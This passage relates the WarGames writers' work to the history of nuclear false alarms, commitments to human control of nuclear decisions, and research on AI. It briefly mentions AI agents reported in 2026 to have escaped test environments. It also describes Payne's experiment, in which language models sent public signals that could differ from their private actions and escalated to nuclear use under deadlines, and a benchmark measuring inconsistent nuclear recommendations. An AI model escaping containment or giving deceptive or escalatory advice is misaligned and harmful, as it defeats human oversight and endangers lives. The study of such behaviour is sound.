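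The sequel sounds less fanciful now than it did in 2023. In 2026 AI developers disclosed cases of agents, which carry out long tasks using software, getting out of their test environments. Parkes's Joshua would have to survive unnoticed for decades, which is harder because a program needs a computer, and the strongest models of 2026 need large numbers of specialised chips that somebody owns and pays for. The disclosures are closer to the original film, in which WOPR, a program meant only to run exercises, affects the real world because it cannot distinguish the two. The agents may have got out for quite different reasons.

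### Generative AI

A search found no public comments by Parkes on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. He has had plenty of occasions to comment. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, partly over the use of AI in writing scripts, and the strike ended seven weeks before the StarTalk episode. His remarks about AI in that episode concern films and their influence, and he does not discuss AI that writes.

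Critics also connected *WarGames* with the new AI systems that year. Their views are easy to mistake for Parkes's, but he is not their source. Slashdot's *How the Movie 'WarGames' Anticipated Our Current AI Fears 40 Years Ago* (2023) quotes a CNN essay's argument that in looking for a solution without people or emotions, "we might sow the seeds for our own destruction". It also quotes the critic Ryan Britt, who found the film's computer, Joshua, frightening because it cannot tell a game from real life. One Slashdot reader objected that the film was not really about a rogue AI, since humans had put the computer in charge. Sound & Vision's *1983's WarGames Provides a Prescient Look at AI* also refers to the writers' strike. Parkes would probably accept Britt's point, because one of the film's writers described Joshua in much the same way on StarTalk.

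Since 2023 Parkes has mostly appeared in public to talk about education and virtual reality. He described Dreamscape Learn in Arizona State University's video *Education through exploration* (2024). On 3 March 2025 the university's Center for Science and the Imagination posted a podcast in which he talked to Ed Finn. Its summary, *Walter Parkes*, lists imagination, film and virtual reality as the subjects. Six days later he gave a keynote on storytelling and technology in education, announced in the League for Innovation's *Innovations 2025 Sunday Keynote* (2025). AI does not appear in any of these descriptions, though he may have brought it up in passing.

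Parkes was among people talking about AI at an education technology conference in San Diego that April. The musician will.i.am announced an AI assistant for students, an OpenAI executive discussed the future of universities, and Dreamscape Learn gave a demonstration at an event called the AI Show. ASU News' *ASU+GSV Summit brings experts together to discuss innovation in education* (2025) quotes Parkes as saying, on a panel about how to engage students, that a story was the most concise and engaging way to express a complex idea, and that science was "increasingly about data and how to model data".

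## What the writers said about machines in nuclear command

Parkes has said little in public about whether a machine should be able to launch nuclear weapons. Lasker has told most of the stories on the subject, and both men have talked more about the people around the machine than about the machine.

One of the writers' early plots put a program in charge of a weapon. In Brown's oral history for *Wired*, Parkes described a version in which the boy communicates by computer with "Uncle Ollie", who turns out to be OLI, the Omnipresent Laser Interceptor, a defensive laser in space run by an intelligent program. Parkes called OLI another version of what became WOPR. He remembered doing a lot of research on lasers, but the writers could never make the plot work. He also thought it too speculative, whereas missile silos, and officers who might refuse to fire from them, already existed.

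### General Hartinger

The writers visited NORAD's headquarters, under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, in the summer of 1980, according to *Wired*. Lasker said that as they walked back to their bus, the commander, General James Hartinger, put a hand on the back of each man's neck and told them he understood they were writing a movie about him. Parkes told him they had to catch the bus to their hotel. Hartinger replied that he had 50,000 men under his command and could get the writers to a hotel, and took them to the bar.

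In this 2008 version, Hartinger supported the script's message, which the writers "kind of simplified" to "machines are taking over". He swore that they were right and added, "I sleep well at night knowing I'm in charge." The writers based General Beringer on him.

Lasker told the story again in MEL Magazine's undated oral history. It had appeared by 19 March 2020, when the technology blog The Loop quoted MEL Magazine, and one contributor mentions that coronavirus is in the news. In this version, the message is "don't get humans out of the loop", and Hartinger says more. He complains that the Defense Department keeps pressing him to speed things up by removing people, mentions that there have been some false alarms, and then says he sleeps well because he is in charge.

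The second version is more useful than "machines are taking over", which could describe dozens of films, because it gives a reason for removing people (speed) and a reason for keeping them (false alarms). Its wording may also be closer to the script, since Lasker admitted in 2008 that the writers had simplified their message, and McKittrick talks about the loop in the film. But by 2020 the debate about autonomous weapons had made "human in the loop" a familiar phrase, and Lasker may have used it to tidy up an old conversation. The general's greeting, his boast about 50,000 men and the line about sleeping well are nearly the same in both versions.

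*Wired*'s date is more plausible than Lasker's. Lasker told MEL Magazine that most of the research happened in 1979, but Hartinger didn't take command of NORAD until January 1980. By that summer, NORAD's computers had produced several false warnings of attack, so it would have been natural for him to mention them.

Strategic Air Command ran the bombers and the missile silos, and only the president could order a nuclear strike. At NORAD, which did not launch missiles, Hartinger was in charge of judging whether a warning was real. The film blurs this division by putting the silos under Beringer, but Hartinger seems to have worried about machines taking over the judging of warnings, not the launch.

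### McKittrick

Parkes's remarks to MovieWeb in 2008 were about McKittrick, the character who wants people removed from the launch process. His long analysis for Dabney Coleman, who played McKittrick, presented the argument at NORAD as partly a conflict between generations. This helps explain why the two sides disagree, but Parkes did not tell MovieWeb which he thought was right.

If Coleman's simpler reading is right, and McKittrick has to say something "so out there" that the general will keep listening, then his proposal to remove the crews is an attention-getting line in a hurried sales pitch. Neither man drew this uncomfortable implication.

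John Draper, a telephone hacker who advised the film, told *Wired* that it was right about finding computers by dialling numbers, but that WOPR was "silly". In the same article, Parkes recalled that the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, had stood at three minutes to midnight. It stood at four when the film opened and moved to three in January 1984.

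### The StarTalk exchange

Reports of Parkes's appearances in 2016 and 2017 do not mention automated launch. The subject came up again on StarTalk in 2023, when one of the hosts, probably Tyson, said that the film's computer controlled the launch codes and could decide on a strike by itself. He called that a scary prospect, "probably more now".

Parkes certainly gave the reply, because the speaker addressed Lasker by name. He said that "even before the AI part of it," there had been a real case in which the military mistook a simulation for an attack. He left Lasker to tell the story and did not discuss AI.

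Tyson later said that a Pentagon advisory board he had served on accepted AI for tasks such as identifying targets but insisted on a human in the loop for any decision to kill. He said this requirement was now part of the military's ethos. In the film, as he remembered it, Joshua could instead do everything by itself.

One of the writers reminded Tyson, who had forgotten, how the computer in *WarGames* came to control the missiles. The missile officers fail their test because they won't kill 100 million people until they get someone on the phone, so their superiors decide to "get rid of the humans". (The officer in the film says 20 million.) The correction matters because the military willingly gives the computer control to solve a staffing problem, rather than losing it to the machine.

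Tyson slightly overstates the board's position. Under the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 AI principles, people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for AI systems. Neither the principles nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires a person to approve every kill, though nuclear weapons come under a stricter rule.

Neither writer said whether he agreed with Tyson, and no later comment by Parkes on the question has been found. In March 2025, The Cipher Brief, a national-security news outlet, gave him an award for storytelling and interviewed him for a podcast. The summary of the episode, *national security hollywood style* (2025), covers break-ins, Reagan and the power of stories, but does not mention AI or automated launch.

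### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Lasker said on StarTalk that he and Parkes were in his Santa Monica apartment, wondering whether anyone would believe their script, when he turned on the CBS Evening News. Walter Cronkite's top story was that the United States had gone on "a full-scale nuclear alert" for three minutes the day before because of a simulation tape left in a computer. Lasker said the two writers then turned off the television and went back to work.

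Lasker had told the story before. In the version in Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames*, published for the film's 35th anniversary, Parkes is the one who becomes discouraged, and Lasker does not say how long the alert lasted. The article's sources include a 2008 DVD documentary and the writers' audio commentary, which it dates to 1998. If that date is right, the 2008 anniversary DVD reused an older recording.

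Such an alarm occurred on 9 November 1979. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained it to President Carter in a report that Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A test scenario had accidentally entered NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within about a minute, officers at several command centres noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. In less than six minutes, they established that the attack was false, without calling the conference that would have included the president.

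Other records are less reassuring. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president aboard. Its *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the story of a wrong tape a distortion. Software for testing NORAD's computers had got into the regular display "inexplicably", and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. In its introduction to another set of documents, the Archive states that NORAD concluded, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was defending his department's system to the president, so his version warrants some caution.

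The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally a row of zeros. Early on 3 June some of the zeros became twos, and Strategic Air Command's displays showed 2 and then 200 missiles coming from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines. After about three minutes, duty officers decided the alarm was false, again because the satellites and radars showed no attack.

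Another false warning came three days later. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), the computers produced almost identical information, and some bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Official notes published by the National Security Archive describe large missile counts that appeared suddenly and differed between command centres. The notes attribute the problem to a bad chip, which cost 46 cents. But Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the chip fail again in tests.

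| | Lasker on StarTalk | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Simulation tape left in a computer | Test scenario on live displays | Probably a faulty chip |
| Length | Three minutes | Under six minutes | About three minutes |
| US nuclear forces | Full-scale alert | No increased alert, according to Brown | Bomber crews started engines |

Lasker may have combined the two alarms. The simulation belongs to 1979, while the three minutes and the alert fit June 1980 better. "Yesterday" is also doubtful for the first alarm, because it happened on a Friday, the newspapers had the story on Sunday, and Cronkite presented the news on weekdays. A similar confusion may have affected a better-known story, in which Brzezinski gets a call at three in the morning about a Soviet attack. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, linked the call to a military exercise tape, and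 so to 1979. Historians have since questioned that date, and the alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington.

None of this undermines Lasker's main point that the script's confusion between simulation and attack was believable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a later, smaller case of the same confusion. During tests on 5 March 1980 at a radar site not yet in service, a simulated target registered as a real one. After the 1979 alarm, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning. McKittrick does the opposite, connecting a computer built for simulations to real missiles.

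Brown concluded that people had made the system safe. He told Carter in 1980 that other faults would probably cause other alarms, and that they had to keep trusting "the human element". Brown's view is surprising from the department that Hartinger complains about in Lasker's account, though officials can praise human judgment and still want people to decide faster.

Two things weaken Brown's conclusion. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the same alarms could have ended worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Also, the officers first compared one display with the satellites and radars, which a computer can do faster. The alarms are a good argument for independent sources of information, but a weaker one for having people make that comparison.

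### Human control today

No nuclear state is known to have done what McKittrick proposes. The Soviet Union probably came closest, with a system called Perimeter. The National Security Archive describes it as a semi-automatic way to retaliate if an attack had killed the leadership. It still relied on a small crew in a deep bunker. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with commanders, the crew could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

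The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning and advice, although a human in the loop may still rely on a machine for both.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement, the first of its kind between the two countries, also called for the prudent and responsible development of military AI. The American review also commits to human control over the information behind the decision, but the joint statement does not.

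According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, all the nuclear states except Israel and North Korea have made some promise of human control. These promises are hard to check from outside, and a state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might be tempted to break one. It could also have a reason to do so openly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible with an automated system behind it, because people have less chance to back down. McKittrick makes a similar argument in *WarGames*, though about missile crews rather than a whole country.

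### Faulty advice and lost time

A machine can contribute to a nuclear war without being able to launch weapons. Before a president decides, other people have to interpret sensor data, judge the enemy's intentions and draw up options, and AI can help with all of this. If the AI makes a mistake, the president may approve a strike based on false information. A human would still make the decision, but could catch the mistake only with independent information and enough time to use it.

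Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile launch, and less if the missiles came from submarines near the coast. In Gates's account, Brzezinski estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Faster analysis could give leaders longer to think. But if it leads both sides to believe that they can decide faster, or that the enemy will, they may lose the extra minutes and the chance to find out that a warning is false.

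Payne's experiment suggests that time pressure affects language models too. Three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, as if by accident, without telling the opponent.

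All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75 percent of its games with a deadline. Payne describes one model, apparently the same one, as passive without a deadline but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when time was running out and it faced defeat.

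Payne's study covered only 21 games, and companies have since released stronger models. The models also played national leaders, a role no government has given them. Every game had a winner, usually by knockout, whereas WOPR learns that nuclear war is futile from simulations that nobody wins.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. They put every version of every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Most of these were threats. Even the model that most often recommended using nuclear weapons did so less than 2 percent of the time.

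The inconsistency is more worrying than the averages. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. An official who asked once would see a confident recommendation and not know that asking again might have produced a different one. Seven of the eight models were most inclined towards nuclear options when advising North Korea. The researchers could not say whether such differences between countries were mistakes, because countries may have good reasons to act differently and the scenarios have no correct answers. Officials would rarely use a model through a multiple-choice test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often one would give bad advice in a real crisis.

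*WarGames* anticipates this danger quite well, mostly in the scenes before its ending. For much of the film, WOPR cannot start a war by itself, but it nearly causes one by showing NORAD an attack that does not exist. Beringer has to decide whether the attack is real. He is luckier than a real commander would be, because he has Falken's advice and can wait for the first explosions. A president who wanted to launch the land-based missiles before an attack destroyed them could not wait that long.

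In WarGames, the attack WOPR shows is either real or imaginary, and a telephone call to the bases is enough to establish which. A language model might give advice that is only slightly wrong, a problem the film does not depict. It could describe a real crisis accurately but overstate the enemy's hostility or leave out a reasonable option, and calling the bases would not reveal these errors.
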